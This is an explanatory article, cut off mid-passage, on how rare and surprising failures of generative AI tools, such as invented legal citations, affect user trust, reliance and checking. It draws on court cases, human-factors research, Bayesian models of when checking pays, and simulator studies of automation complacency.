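# How rare, surprising failures shape user trust in generative AI tools

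## Rare failures, trust and checking: the background

Generative AI tools are programs that produce text, computer code or images on request. The best known are chatbots such as ChatGPT, but similar tools are now built into legal databases, word processors and search engines. They answer correctly so often that many users seldom see a mistake. When users do notice one, they may become too suspicious of a tool that is usually right, or they may forget the mistake within days. Psychologists and engineers were studying this problem long before chatbots existed, first in factories and airliners.

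One such failure occurred in a Washington lawsuit, *Smith v. Athena Construction Group, Inc* (2025). One of the plaintiff's lawyers had used the legal database Westlaw for twenty years. In the summer of 2024 he began using an AI product from its rival Lexis to search for legal propositions and help frame arguments. "I have never had a problem or issue using this tool," he told the court a year later. 404 Media's *18 Lawyers Caught Using AI Explain Why They Did It* printed that statement without his name, and a tracker of court orders kept by the law firm Ropes & Gray quotes matching words from the Smith docket. By then he had drafted a brief with nine case citations, all of them faulty. One case did not exist, four others came with invented quotations, and four did not support the point for which he had cited them. He had ignored a warning from Lexis and had not looked the citations up.

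Law360's *Atty Sanctioned For 'Reckless' AI Use In DC FCA Case* (2025) reported that the opposing lawyers discovered the errors. The colleagues who filed the brief for him had not verified his citations either. Because he had also run the text through two AI writing aids, and at first suspected those, it never became quite clear which program caused which error. The judge ordered him to pay the costs the brief had caused the other side.

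After an episode like this, a user may abandon a useful tool. A Texas lawyer in 404 Media's collection did something similar. After his law clerk drafted a filing with AI without his knowledge, he forbade his staff to use AI at all. He had never used it himself, so he gave up little. He also began to require a printout of every cited case with the relevant passage marked, which would catch an invented case whatever its source.

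The opposite worry is that the user checks carefully for a few weeks, finds nothing wrong, and stops. In 2023 two New York lawyers filed at least six court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of rulings in such cases, lists theirs as a landmark. The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) recalled hoping that the story would "inoculate" other lawyers. By May 2025 the database held 116 cases, 20 of them from that month alone, and by October 2026 it held 2,184, according to the legal-data company Vaquill (2026). Growing use of AI could explain much of that rise, and people learn much less from reading about a stranger's failure than from experiencing their own. But the figures show that unchecked citations have continued despite the publicity.

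### Trust, reliance and checking

Human factors research studies how people work with machines. In this field, *Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) called over-reliance on automation "misuse", and *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) applied the opposite term, "disuse", to people who reject what automation can do for them.

*Trust* is a user's belief about how dependable a tool is, and researchers usually measure it with ratings or bets. Reliance and checking are behaviours, and they may not match that belief. *Reliance* means using the tool, accepting its output or acting on it. Lee and See point out that reliance comes in degrees. For example, a lawyer might let an AI tool suggest lines of argument but never take a quotation from it. *Checking* is the effort a user spends on verifying an output before acting on it.

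The Washington lawyer's trust clearly fell. He wrote that before these events he would have "highly recommended" the tool. The court's order does not record how he worked afterwards, but he could, for example, have rated the tool four out of ten instead of nine and still pasted in its citations as before when a brief was due at midnight. A survey would then have measured a drop in trust even though his reliance had not changed. Lee and See argue that trust guides reliance, especially when a system is too complex to understand fully, but a deadline can also affect how much people rely on it.

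Lawyers have filed fictitious citations even after being warned. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* describes a foreclosure appeal in which a lawyer's opening brief cited six cases that did not exist. After the other side pointed this out, the lawyer conceded "a serious error" in later papers but cited more fictitious cases in them, bringing the total to 23. At the Wall Street firm Sullivan & Cromwell, mandatory training told lawyers to "trust nothing and verify everything", according to Canadian Lawyer's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologizes to US bankruptcy judge for AI‑generated errors*, yet in April 2026 the firm had to apologise for invented authorities in an emergency motion. This is good evidence that telling people to distrust a tool does not by itself make them check, though the training is poor evidence of what any one lawyer believed at the time.

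Trust and checking are *calibrated* when they match the tool's actual error rate and how serious its errors are. If a tool is right 99 times in 100, a home cook can reasonably skip checking, but a lawyer should still look up every citation, because that takes minutes and a false one can lead to a fine.

*Complacency* means checking less than the risk warrants because the tool has worked well so far. Psychologists link it to competing demands on attention, an account that *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) developed from earlier experiments. *Automation bias* means following a machine's advice instead of searching for information oneself. Mosier and colleagues described it as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing" (quoted in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring decisions). It leads to *commission errors*, in which a person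 acts on wrong advice, and *omission errors*, in which a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. For example, a lawyer might cite a case the tool invented (commission) or overlook a damaging precedent because the tool did not list it (omission).

The two ideas overlap, but only complacency depends on past experience with the tool. If the Washington lawyer looked up the tool's citations in his first months and then stopped, he grew complacent. If he pasted them in unread from the first day, automation bias is the better description, because a year of apparent success didn't change his behaviour. His statement to the court is consistent with both explanations.

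His case also shows why it matters who notices an error. A *seen failure* is one that the user learns of, and an *unseen failure* is one that the user doesn't notice. *Feedback*, meaning information from outside the tool on whether an output was right, often turns an unseen failure into a seen one. Here the feedback came from an opponent who had good reason to look for errors. Most users have no such opponent, and many errors stay hidden even in court. Charlotin told the American broadcaster NPR, in a story that Michigan Public (2025) published, that he suspected there were "many, many, many more" cases than he had recorded, because courts and parties find them embarrassing. *Disclosure* is anything a provider tells users about errors before, with or after an output, such as the Lexis warning.

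### Control rooms and cockpits

The classic account of the problem is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which concerns chemical plants and power stations. Bainbridge, a psychologist, argued that designers automate whatever they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The operator then mostly monitors the process, but must take over on the rare occasions when something goes wrong. Taking over requires more skill than routine operation, yet manual skill and working knowledge of the plant both decay without practice. The operator also needs an up-to-date picture of what the process is doing, which takes time to build. Operators of manual plants would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get it.

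Experiments on vigilance had also found that even highly motivated people cannot effectively monitor a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Bainbridge concluded that automatic alarms must detect unlikely faults, which raises the question of who notices when an alarm breaks. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are". The last irony is therefore that the most successful automated systems, which seldom need human intervention, may need the most spending on operator training.

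This argument draws on other people's findings and includes no new experiment, and its strongest claims are about people monitoring dials. A lawyer reading a draft is doing something more active, but the division of labour still applies. The machine does the routine work, and the person is responsible for the exceptions while getting less and less practice at recognising them.

The same paper also describes disuse. Bainbridge knew of a plant where operators switched the process to manual at night when no managers were present. The paper also cites a study in which operators performed worse with computer aid, because they still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work. Checking always takes effort, so a user who verifies everything may be better off without the tool.

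The next body of evidence came from airline cockpits. In *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, Woods and Sarter (1998) used surveys, incident reports, full-mission simulations and conversations with pilots and instructors to study *automation surprises*. An automation surprise is a machine action, or a failure to act, that the crew did not expect and cannot immediately explain. Pilots typically asked "What is it doing now?" and "How did I get into this mode?"

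Such a surprise builds up in steps. A pilot enters a wrong setting, or the autoflight system changes mode on its own in response to earlier inputs and flight conditions. The crew then expects the aircraft to do something other than what it is set up to do. The displays show the true state, but crews generally do not notice the mismatch until the aircraft flies through the altitude where it should have levelled off, when there may be little time to recover. Woods and Sarter found the danger greatest when the system acts without an immediate instruction, when users do not fully understand how it works, and when it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next.

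Most of these episodes ended harmlessly, partly because pilots learned to work around the trouble. They kept using the automation but avoided the features that had surprised them, a response that fits neither of the two worries. One training manager said, "Well, we don't use those features or capabilities." An AI user who has found one invented citation could likewise keep using the tool for drafting and get citations elsewhere.

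### How generative AI differs from an autopilot

An automation surprise can happen without a malfunction. Designers often told Woods and Sarter that the system had "performed as designed", and the problem was what the crew expected of it. An invented citation, by contrast, is an error in the output itself, and it surprises no one until somebody looks it up.

This is largely because wrong output reads as fluently as right output. An altimeter shows when an aircraft has missed its altitude, but a false quotation has the same grammar, tone and formatting as a true one. Calvert (2026) reports in *A Ceaseless Struggle* that the errors reaching American courts now often take the form of false quotations and misstated law, which are harder to detect than nonexistent cases. The Washington brief already fit this pattern. Eight of its nine cases were real, so a quick search to check that each case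 existed would have exposed only one of the nine faults.

These failures also come with no alarm. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously". A machine-learning system may instead make a confident but wrong prediction when it meets a case unlike those in its training, as *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* warned of medical software. A busy clinician may then stop considering alternatives. Lexis did give a warning, but nothing in the lawyer's account suggests that it identified the particular citations that were wrong.

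Generative AI tools also make errors on tasks that look easy. People judge a task's difficulty by how hard it is for people. Copying a sentence accurately from a judgment is clerical work, while finding a persuasive line of argument takes training, so a reader who sees the tool argue persuasively will naturally assume that it can copy accurately. In the Washington brief, some of the errors were in the quotations. This makes it hard to isolate the risky features as the pilots did, because users cannot tell whether a task is risky by how easy it looks.

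Pilots who move to a new type of aircraft go through transition training, whereas a provider can replace the model behind a chatbot overnight, under the same name and in the same window. What users learned about where the old version failed may then lead them to trust the new one too much or too little. A familiar name can also hide the fact that a tool uses AI. One Louisiana lawyer in 404 Media's collection said that she had verified her citations in Westlaw Precision, not realising that this version of a trusted database included AI-assisted research that could itself produce fictitious authorities.

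### What counts as rare

There is no agreed threshold for a rare failure, but a workable one is an error in about one answer in a hundred or fewer, on the tasks the user actually brings. Someone who asks a tool twenty questions each working day would then get a wrong answer about once a week. At one error in a thousand, they would get one about every ten weeks, and the *first failure*, the first error a user meets after a run of correct performance, would come after hundreds of good answers.

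Those figures count all errors, but users respond only to the ones they notice. Someone who checks one answer in ten, and gets no other feedback, will see only a tenth of the errors, so a mediocre tool can look excellent. Legal research tools are one example. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues that measured false or unsupported output at rates of 17 to 33 percent. Even at the lower rate, the Washington lawyer would have had about a one in forty chance of getting twenty sound answers in a row. His year without a problem suggests that his questions were much easier than the researchers' test, or that he had been missing errors.

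Experiments have the opposite difficulty, because they need enough errors to occur within a session. If each volunteer worked through thirty answers with an error rate of 1 percent, only about a quarter of volunteers would see any error, and the experimenter would learn little from the rest. Many experiments therefore use error rates of 10 to 50 percent. At 20 percent, a volunteer sees six errors on average in perhaps half an hour. If that volunteer's trust then drops sharply, the drop may be well calibrated, since the tool is unreliable. It doesn't measure how people respond to one bad answer after five hundred good ones.

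## Formal models: how much should one failure change a user's mind?

Nobody can say that a user has overreacted to a failure without some idea of what a reasonable reaction would be. Probability theory provides one. Suppose the owner of a small wholesale business uses an AI tool to draft price quotes, twenty a day. At the start she has no idea how often it makes mistakes, so she treats every error rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. Assume for now that customers promptly report every wrong quote. After *s* correct quotes and *f* wrong ones, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives her an expected error rate of

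(*f* + 1) / (*s* + *f* + 2)

After ten working days and 200 correct quotes, the estimated error rate is 1/202, or about 0.5 percent. When the tool then leaves a zero off a price, the estimate rises to 2/203, or about 1 percent.

The estimated error rate doubles from 0.5 to 1 percent, but estimated reliability falls only from 99.5 to 99 percent, which would hardly show on a ten-point trust scale. The formula gives the same estimate whether the failure comes before or after the 200 correct quotes. If the tool's error rate is constant, a first failure after a long run therefore deserves no special weight, however startling it feels.

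### When a check is worth its cost

The estimate matters because it determines whether she should check. A check is worth making when

error rate × chance of catching the error × harm > cost of the check

If a check takes $3 of her time and catches 80 percent of errors, and a wrong quote costs her $500, the threshold is 3 / (0.8 × 500), or 0.75 percent. Before the failure, a check would have saved her $1.98 on average, so she was right to skip it. After the failure it saves $3.94, so she should start checking. Another 64 correct quotes bring the estimate back under the threshold, and she can stop. She would have followed the rule exactly, but an observer who saw her caution wear off in just over three days might conclude that she had forgotten the lesson. If the failure had come after 264 correct quotes instead of 200, it should not have changed her checking.

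These results depend heavily on what she believed beforehand. The table below applies the same threshold to four sets of starting beliefs, each followed by 200 correct quotes and one failure.

| What the owner believes at the start | Estimate before the failure | Estimate after it | Further correct quotes before she can stop checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| All error rates are equally likely | 0.50% | 0.99% | 64 |
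| Very low and very high rates are likelier (the "Jeffreys prior") | 0.25% | 0.74% | No need to start |
| All rates are equally likely, but a published test found 5 errors in 1,000 outputs | 0.50% | 0.58% | No need to start |
| The rate is 0.5%, with a 2% chance that last night's update raised it to 10% | 0.69% | 3.3% | 28 |

The published test doesn't change her initial estimate but makes her much more confident in it, so one failure barely moves it. With the possible update, her trust should fall sharply after a failure, because a failure is much more likely under the bad new version than under the good old one. It should then recover quickly if the next few quotes are fine. A strong reaction can therefore be as reasonable as a weak one. But people may not be very good at adjusting this way. *Patterns of choice adaptation in dynamic risky environments* (2022) reviews experiments in which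 people found it hard to detect that the odds had changed and relied too much on their earliest experiences.

Other models include costs that the simple rule leaves out. In *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), a worker who catches an error has to redo the task, so the benefit of catching it is the harm avoided minus the cost of redoing the work. If writing a quote herself takes $30 of the owner's time, her threshold rises slightly, to 0.8 percent. The model also allows for checks of different depth, from a light check that finds conspicuous errors to a deeper one that involves recalculating, looking things up elsewhere or asking an expert. Light checks are of little value for generative AI because its errors are often inconspicuous.

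The owner could also throw the draft away. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) analyses whether to accept an answer, reject it, or pay for a thorough check, and proves that the best policy has two thresholds. If the thorough check costs $3 and catches every error, and discarding a good draft wastes $30, the owner should accept a draft when she is more than 99.4 percent sure it is good, discard it when she is less than 10 percent sure, and check it otherwise.

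This middle range shrinks as checks become more expensive, and it vanishes at about $28 a check. *AI-Augmented Research* (2026), which models readers who can consult an AI summary of research, also has a cost above which checking is never the best choice and readers only compare trusting the summary with ignoring it. Blind acceptance and abandonment can therefore both be sensible when checking costs too much. A provider that wants users to check should make checking cheaper, for instance by linking each claim to the passage that supports it.

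Effort also runs out during the day. *PA-User* (2026) describes a simulated user who accepts, verifies or discards each item depending on trust, the stakes and how much effort is left. Each check uses up some of that effort. The stakes range from 0.20 for simple explanations to 0.95 for medicine. The simulation shows how someone could stop checking late in the day without trusting the tool any more than they did in the morning, though it is not evidence of how people actually behave.

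The calculation is different for AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, because an early error can spoil every later step. If each step has a 1 percent chance of going wrong, a thirty-step task will contain an error about 26 percent of the time. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) modelled how often an agent should pause for confirmation, given the time people need to confirm its work, find an error, correct it and redo the later steps. In a test with 48 people, pausing at intermediate points on the model's schedule cut completion time by 13.54 percent compared with a single confirmation at the end, and 81 percent of participants preferred it. In a smaller preliminary study, one participant said of checking every step, "I'd rather do it myself." Because the 48 participants were repairing agents that made mistakes, the results don't show whether people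 would still check carefully after weeks of finding nothing wrong.

### Luck and unseen errors

Two people can reason equally well about the same tool and reach opposite conclusions because they saw different results. Suppose the tool's true error rate is 0.5 percent and each person uses it 100 times. No one's observed error rate can match the true rate, since that would require half a failure. About 61 percent of people will see no failures (0.995 to the power of 100 is 0.61). The other 39 percent will see at least one, which gives them an observed error rate of at least 1 percent, double the true rate.

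If a tool fails in 0.5 percent of uses, 37 percent of people will have seen no failures after 200 uses. With the owner's costs and a uniform prior, they would skip checks and the other 63 percent would make them. A $3 check saves only $2 on average at this failure rate, so the 63 percent are checking too much, even though their reasoning is sound. If the true rate were 1 percent, checking would be worthwhile, and the 13 percent who had seen no failures would be checking too little. So a survey that found some users wary of a tool and others relaxed about it wouldn't show that either group is irrational.

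When failures are still rarer, most people never see one. Wickens, in *Black Swans, Complacency and Automation Bias*, says a failure with a 0.1 percent rate "never" happens to the typical user. At that rate, 90 percent of people see no failures in 100 uses, but only 37 percent see none in 1,000, so heavy users will probably see failures that occasional users never do.

All of this assumes that users learn of every error. Suppose instead that the owner's customers say nothing when a quote is too low. She checks one quote in five and catches 80 percent of the errors in those. If the true error rate is 0.5 percent, she will notice errors in 0.005 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.08 percent of quotes, or one in 1,250. The tool makes a mistake every two weeks on average, but she notices one about every three months.

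She can correct for this by counting only the quotes she has checked as evidence about the tool. Suppose she has sent out 200 quotes, checked 40 of them and found no errors. Starting from the same uniform prior, her estimate should be about 3 percent, and a check is still worth about $12 to her. If she counts all 200 quotes as correct, her estimate will be 0.5 percent and she will stop checking much too early. The Washington lawyer's year without a problem may also have included unchecked work that he counted as correct.

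The simple rule leaves out the value of the information that checks provide. If the owner stops checking completely, she will learn nothing more about the tool unless somebody complains, and she could miss an update that made it worse. So an occasional spot check may be worth its $3 even when it is unlikely to catch an error.

### Rare events, experienced and described

Few people do such sums. The best evidence on how they deal with rare events comes from experiments with gambles. Much of it concerns the difference between *decisions from experience*, where people learn the odds by trying something repeatedly, and *decisions from description*, where somebody tells them the odds. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) gives vaccination as an example. A parent who looks up the side effects of a childhood vaccine reads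 that about 1 child in 14,000 has a seizure. The doctor knows the same figure but has also vaccinated many children without seeing one have a seizure, and may worry less.

In their experiment, 100 students in Haifa chose between pairs of gambles for small sums of money. Half of the students read the odds. The others saw two unmarked buttons and could press each as often as they liked to see what it paid before making one choice for real money. One of the six problems closely resembles the decision to pay for a check. Students could lose 3 points for certain or take a 10 percent chance of losing 32. The certain loss was slightly better on average, and 64 percent of the students who read the odds chose it, compared with only 28 percent of those who pressed the buttons. Across the six problems, students who read the odds chose as if the rare event were more likely than it was, while those who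 learned from experience chose as if it were less likely.

The researchers found two reasons for this. First, people took small samples, with a median of 15 presses across both buttons, and 78 percent of them saw the rare event less often than its true odds implied. In the problem about losses, all 12 students who had seen the big loss less often than expected took the gamble, compared with 6 of the other 13. Second, people gave more weight to what they had seen recently. The second half of each person's presses predicted 75 percent of final choices, while the first half predicted only 59 percent. A rare event is usually not among the most recent results, so people give it too little weight even when their sample is large.

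Fox and Hadar objected in 2006 that sampling error could explain the difference, since people can reasonably ignore a rare event they have never drawn. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, answer that people underweight rare events by more than sampling error can explain. The dispute matters for AI tools because the two explanations call for different remedies. If the problem is sampling error, a provider could largely solve it by telling users the true error rate. But if people also give too little weight to failures they have seen, even a well-informed user with years of experience may check the tool's output too little.

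The study also used "rare" loosely, for any event with a probability of 20 percent or less. The rarest event it tested had a probability of 2.5 percent, five times the error rate of the owner's tool. Each point was worth only two cents. The results are probably a better guide to the direction of people's errors than to their size.

There is some evidence that checking follows the same pattern. In *Click or skip*, Roth, Wänke and Erev observed that people skip terms and conditions even when a quick look could save them money, yet check their phones while driving. In three of their four laboratory experiments, decisions about checking resembled other decisions from experience. This fits the idea that people learn to check when checking usually helps, even if only a little, and to stop when it usually finds nothing, even if the rare catch is valuable. Users of a good AI tool may therefore learn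 to stop checking its output, because they nearly always find nothing wrong.

AI users have information from both description and experience. News stories about invented citations are descriptions, as are the notices under chat windows that the tool can make mistakes, though neither usually gives a probability. A person who has had months of good answers might be alarmed by such a story and still paste in an answer without reading it a few hours later.

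### What a surprise does

Although a long run of good results may make people too relaxed, Nevo and Erev proposed in *On Surprise, Change, and the Effect of Recent Outcomes* (2012) that surprise triggers change. The more an outcome differs from what people have come to expect, the less likely they are to repeat their last choice. A user who has been accepting every answer and then sees a glaring error will probably do something different next time, such as check the answer or try another tool.

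But this idea doesn't always predict more caution. When a user's check has just caught a rare and serious error, that unusually good result is also a surprise, and it could make the user less likely to check the next output.

The effect of a rare event can also rise and fall over time. *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025) summarizes human experiments in which people at first behave as if the event had become less likely to recur, most strongly about three rounds later. Their sensitivity to it then grows, peaks after 12 to 15 rounds and fades. Researchers call this the "wavy recency effect". If it applies to AI tools, someone who asks twenty questions a day could go through most of the cycle in that time, and an experiment that recorded only the next five responses would include the dip but end before the peak.

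The wavy recency effect may not apply to someone who has given up the tool. *Learning in settings with partial feedback and the wavy recency effect* found that rare bad outcomes produced the effect when people had complete feedback, including the results of options they had not chosen, but not when they saw only the results of their own choices. Partial feedback can lead to a "hot stove effect", in which people avoid an option after a bad outcome and so never find out that it is usually safe. A user who drops a research tool after one invented citation gets no further answers from it, so nothing will correct an exaggerated view of its error rate. Someone who keeps using the tool without checking its answers has the opposite problem, because each unchecked answer seems to confirm that the tool works.

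### Trust as a running score

Other researchers have modelled trust itself. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, represent it as a running score between 0 and 1. After task *i*, the predicted level of trust is

trust = α*ᵢ* / (α*ᵢ* + β*ᵢ*)

where α is a tally of successes and β a tally of failures. Each success adds an amount *w*ₛ to α, and each failure adds an amount *w*_f to β. The two starting tallies represent the person's attitude before using the machine. If both tallies start at 1 and both weights are 1, the equation is simply the owner's Bayesian formula, with reliability in place of the error rate.

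Guo and Yang fitted the equation to data from an earlier experiment in which 39 people each supervised four simulated drones through 100 trials. The drones looked for threats, and participants rated their trust after every trial. The model's predictions had a typical error of 0.072 on the 0-to-1 scale, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two older models. For most participants, *w*_f was larger than *w*ₛ, so a failure moved trust more than a success did.

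A moderate tendency to weight failures more heavily than successes could make a user's caution last much longer. Guo and Yang illustrate the equation with weights of 50 for failures and 20 for successes. If the owner weighted her evidence in that ratio, and her trust score were a true estimate of the tool's reliability, one failure after 200 correct quotes would raise her estimated error rate from 0.5 to 1.7 percent, compared with 1 percent under equal weights. She would then need 263 more correct quotes before she stopped checking, about four times the 64 she would need under equal weights.

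The equation also makes trust harder to shift as experience accumulates. With equal weights, a failure after five successes lowers trust by 11 percentage points, while a failure after 200 successes lowers it by half a point. This conflicts with the idea that surprise triggers change, because a failure is most surprising after a long run of successes, when, according to the equation, it should do almost no damage to trust. The drone experiment can't resolve this conflict because its detectors were only 70 to 90 percent reliable, so no participant would have had hundreds of successes before the first failure. Laboratory measurements of how trust recovers provide more direct evidence.

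Some participants also did not behave as the equation predicts. Guo and Yang sorted them into three groups: "Bayesian decision makers", whose trust followed the model and settled down; "oscillators", whose trust kept swinging; and "disbelievers", who gave very low ratings throughout. Averaging across these groups could produce a smooth curve that described hardly any of the participants. The model also assumes that people learn at once whether each task succeeded. With an AI tool, an error that the user did not notice would count as a success and increase trust.

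Some errors may hardly affect trust even when people suspect them. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) studied participants who judged images with the help of AI recommendations. It identified 3,122 occasions on which a participant was at least 90 percent sure of an answer, the AI contradicted it, and the participant barely changed their answer. The participant probably thought the AI was wrong in these cases. On the next image, participants moved towards the AI's recommendation slightly less, by under one percentage point after statistical adjustment, and only one of three measures of the change was statistically significant. This is weak support for the fear that one mistake destroys trust, since participants had only their own judgement to go on in deciding that the AI was wrong.

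### Is complacency irrational?

By the checking rule, someone who rarely checks a reliable tool may be behaving sensibly. Moray and Inagaki argued similarly in *Attention and Complacency* (2000) that automation researchers were too quick to call operators complacent for missing a failure. An operator with many instruments cannot watch them all at once, and should look at a reliable one only occasionally. Even a perfect operator will miss some failures that happen while they are rightly looking at something else. On this view, complacency means checking less often than is optimal, so researchers cannot diagnose it without first working out the optimal rate.

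The wholesaler's case shows how strong this objection is. If she knows that her tool's error rate is 0.5 percent, her best policy is to check nothing, even though she will miss every error. If a psychologist planted a mistake in one of her quotes, she would miss it and the psychologist might call her complacent, although checking every quote would have left her worse off.

Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, tried to calculate the optimum. They modeled a flight simulation in which one of several tasks was automated, assigned costs to different ways of dividing attention, and applied the model to published results. People with consistently reliable automation monitored less efficiently than they could have. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, whereas complacency should make monitoring worse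 as people have more good experience with the automation. This partly supports Moray and Inagaki, since poor monitoring turned out not to be the same thing as complacency, but it does not show that the operators were sampling well.

One good reply to the objection is that sensible sampling requires a sound estimate of the error rate, which people who rarely check cannot get from their own experience. The owner who counts unchecked quotes as correct may follow the checking rule exactly and still check far too little. Another good reply is that people can look at something without taking it in. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* argues that complacency is a matter of attention. If so, counting how often someone looked at a display or opened a cited case may miss it.

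How much checking is enough also depends on who is harmed by a mistake. A lawyer might reasonably judge that the small risk of a fine doesn't justify looking up every citation, but the client could lose the case, and the court and the other side have to spend time on the false citations. The best amount of checking for the user may be far too little for everyone affected. Researchers therefore have to decide whose losses to count before they can apply Moray and Inagaki's test.

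Some experiments avoid much of this difficulty by using tasks with a clear standard. For example, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) compared the information operators looked at with the information they needed to verify an automated diagnosis. An operator who skips a necessary reading has not fully verified the diagnosis, even if it turns out to be correct. But whether the operator *should* have verified it depends on how often the aid is wrong, how much time and effort the reading takes, and how much harm an error would do.

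To distinguish complacency from sensible sampling, researchers have to record more than whether people missed a failure. They need the tool's true error rate, the time and effort a check takes, the chance that a check succeeds and the harm that an error causes. They also need to know which errors each participant has seen and what error rate each participant expects, because someone who checks too little after a lucky run of correct outputs has a different problem from someone who knows the risk and ignores it. And they must measure checking directly, output by output. Wickens warns against substituting trust ratings, because trust often correlates weakly with actual dependence on automation.

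Acceptance rates are not enough either. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) compares people's decisions with those of an ideal user who has the same information, and measures how much lower people's payoffs are. It attributes part of this loss to relying on the AI too much or too little overall, and part to failing to tell good advice from bad. In its reanalysis of an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, losses from relying too much or too little were similar whether people saw the AI's accuracy or a heatmap explaining its prediction, but people who saw the accuracy were better at telling good advice from bad.

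The most direct test would be to change the stakes. If the cost of an error in a quote rises from $500 to $5,000, the owner's threshold falls from 0.75 to 0.075 percent, and after 200 clean quotes she should go back to checking every quote. A user who had been sampling sensibly would do so. If she knew that the stakes had risen and that checks still cost $3 but carried on as before, she would be complacent by Moray and Inagaki's own standard.

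## Simulator studies: do operators notice the first failure?

Simulators let researchers measure whether an operator checks each of the automation's outputs. They choose when the automation will fail, log which readings the operator looks at, and compare the results with those of people who do the same job by hand. They can also let the automation work perfectly for a couple of hours before its first mistake. But each participant can experience a first failure only once, so a study with forty participants yields only forty observations of how people respond to one.

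### Complacency as a problem of attention

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey attributed complacency to how people divide their attention. People doing several jobs at once give most of their attention to the manual ones, which would go wrong without it, and less to a job that a machine seems to be doing well. Usually the machine is doing it well, so nothing bad happens and the habit grows stronger. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, describe a loop in which good results raise trust, trust leads people to put less effort into checking, and the lack of bad consequences reinforces the reduced checking.

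If complacency comes from inattention rather than from thinking too highly of the machine, publishing the true error rate might not cure it, because a user could know the rate exactly and still fail to take in an error on the screen. Parasuraman and Manzey's review found complacency in experts as well as novices. It concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency, and that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias.

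*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence of complacency. Forty people completed four 30-minute sessions of a simple flight simulation on a personal computer. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored the engine gauges for malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, which the participants were supposed to catch. Its reliability stayed constant at a high or low level for some participants, and switched between the two levels every ten minutes for others.

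After about 20 minutes, people with constant automation caught substantially fewer failures than people whose automation kept changing. As a baseline, Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2017) report in *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* that participants detected over 70 percent of malfunctions when they monitored the gauges without automation. Their detection rate dropped substantially when automation monitored the gauges and they handled the other two tasks.

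When participants' only task was to monitor the gauges, they detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the routine's reliability varied. This is good evidence for the attentional account, because trust alone would not explain why complacency disappeared when there were no competing tasks.

The routine must have failed fairly often, because it switched between high and low reliability every ten minutes. The experiment therefore shows how operators' attention drifts away from a machine that fails regularly, not whether they notice a first failure after a long run without errors.

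The single-task result may also be too encouraging, because people's minds wander when very little happens. Gouraud and colleagues describe a simulator study in which pilots who didn't need to interact with the system thought more about unrelated matters as the level of automation rose. Someone whose only job is to read AI drafts might check them well during half an hour with many errors but badly during an afternoon with none.

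### Rare events in the cockpit

Pilots miss many rare events. Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009), in *Predicting Pilot Performance in Off-Nominal Conditions*, pooled 35 studies from realistic flight simulators. Each study included an abnormal event, such as an engine failure or another aircraft straying onto the runway. The researchers classed an event as truly surprising if, for example, it came on the last landing of an otherwise trouble-free series, and as merely unexpected if, for example, a different system had already failed earlier in the experiment. When the event occurred outside the cockpit window, pilots missed 50 percent of the truly surprising ones but only 23 percent of the merely unexpected ones.

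One failure may therefore make people more alert to others, even of a different kind. A chatbot user who catches an invented statistic might read the next few answers more closely and notice a misquotation too. But the comparison is between different studies, and nobody randomly assigned pilots to one kind of event or the other. Wickens and colleagues took care to avoid major mismatches, such as comparing novices with experts, but the events may have differed in other ways, such as how noticeable they were.

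Many of the events were also not automation failures. A pilot who overlooks an aircraft on the runway was not necessarily relying on a machine to spot it. The 50 percent figure is better evidence of how well people notice rare events than of how much they trust automation.

The pooled studies show that a useful display can make surprising events harder to notice. Some pilots flew with a "highway in the sky", which draws the planned flight path on the instrument panel. They missed 55 percent of truly surprising events outside the window, compared with 26 percent for pilots without it. This could happen even when the display's guidance was correct, apparently because it held the pilots' attention so well that they looked outside less.

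People miss rare things even when searching is their only task. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for target objects in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the targets when half of the images contained one, but 30 percent when only 1 percent of the images did, partly because they gave up each search sooner.

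No machine was advising these volunteers, so misplaced trust cannot explain the result. If the result carries over to reading, people will miss a larger share of an AI tool's errors as the tool improves, although the total number they miss can still fall steeply. At the volunteers' miss rates, someone who read 1,000 answers would miss 35 errors if half the answers were wrong, but only 3 if 1 percent were.

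### Looking but not seeing

Manzey and colleagues ran an experiment that is much closer to a user's first wrong answer from an AI tool. They trained 56 engineering students to look after a simulated life-support system in a space capsule. When a fault occurred, such as a leaking valve, an alarm came on and the student had to identify the cause and order the right repair. A quarter of the students did this unaided. The others had an automated aid that named a cause, which they could check by clicking to open gauges and graphs. The researchers told these students that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and warned them to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair.

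The aid then gave 18 correct diagnoses over two hours of work, followed by a wrong one. Some versions of the aid did more of the job than others, but many students in every aided group followed the wrong diagnosis.

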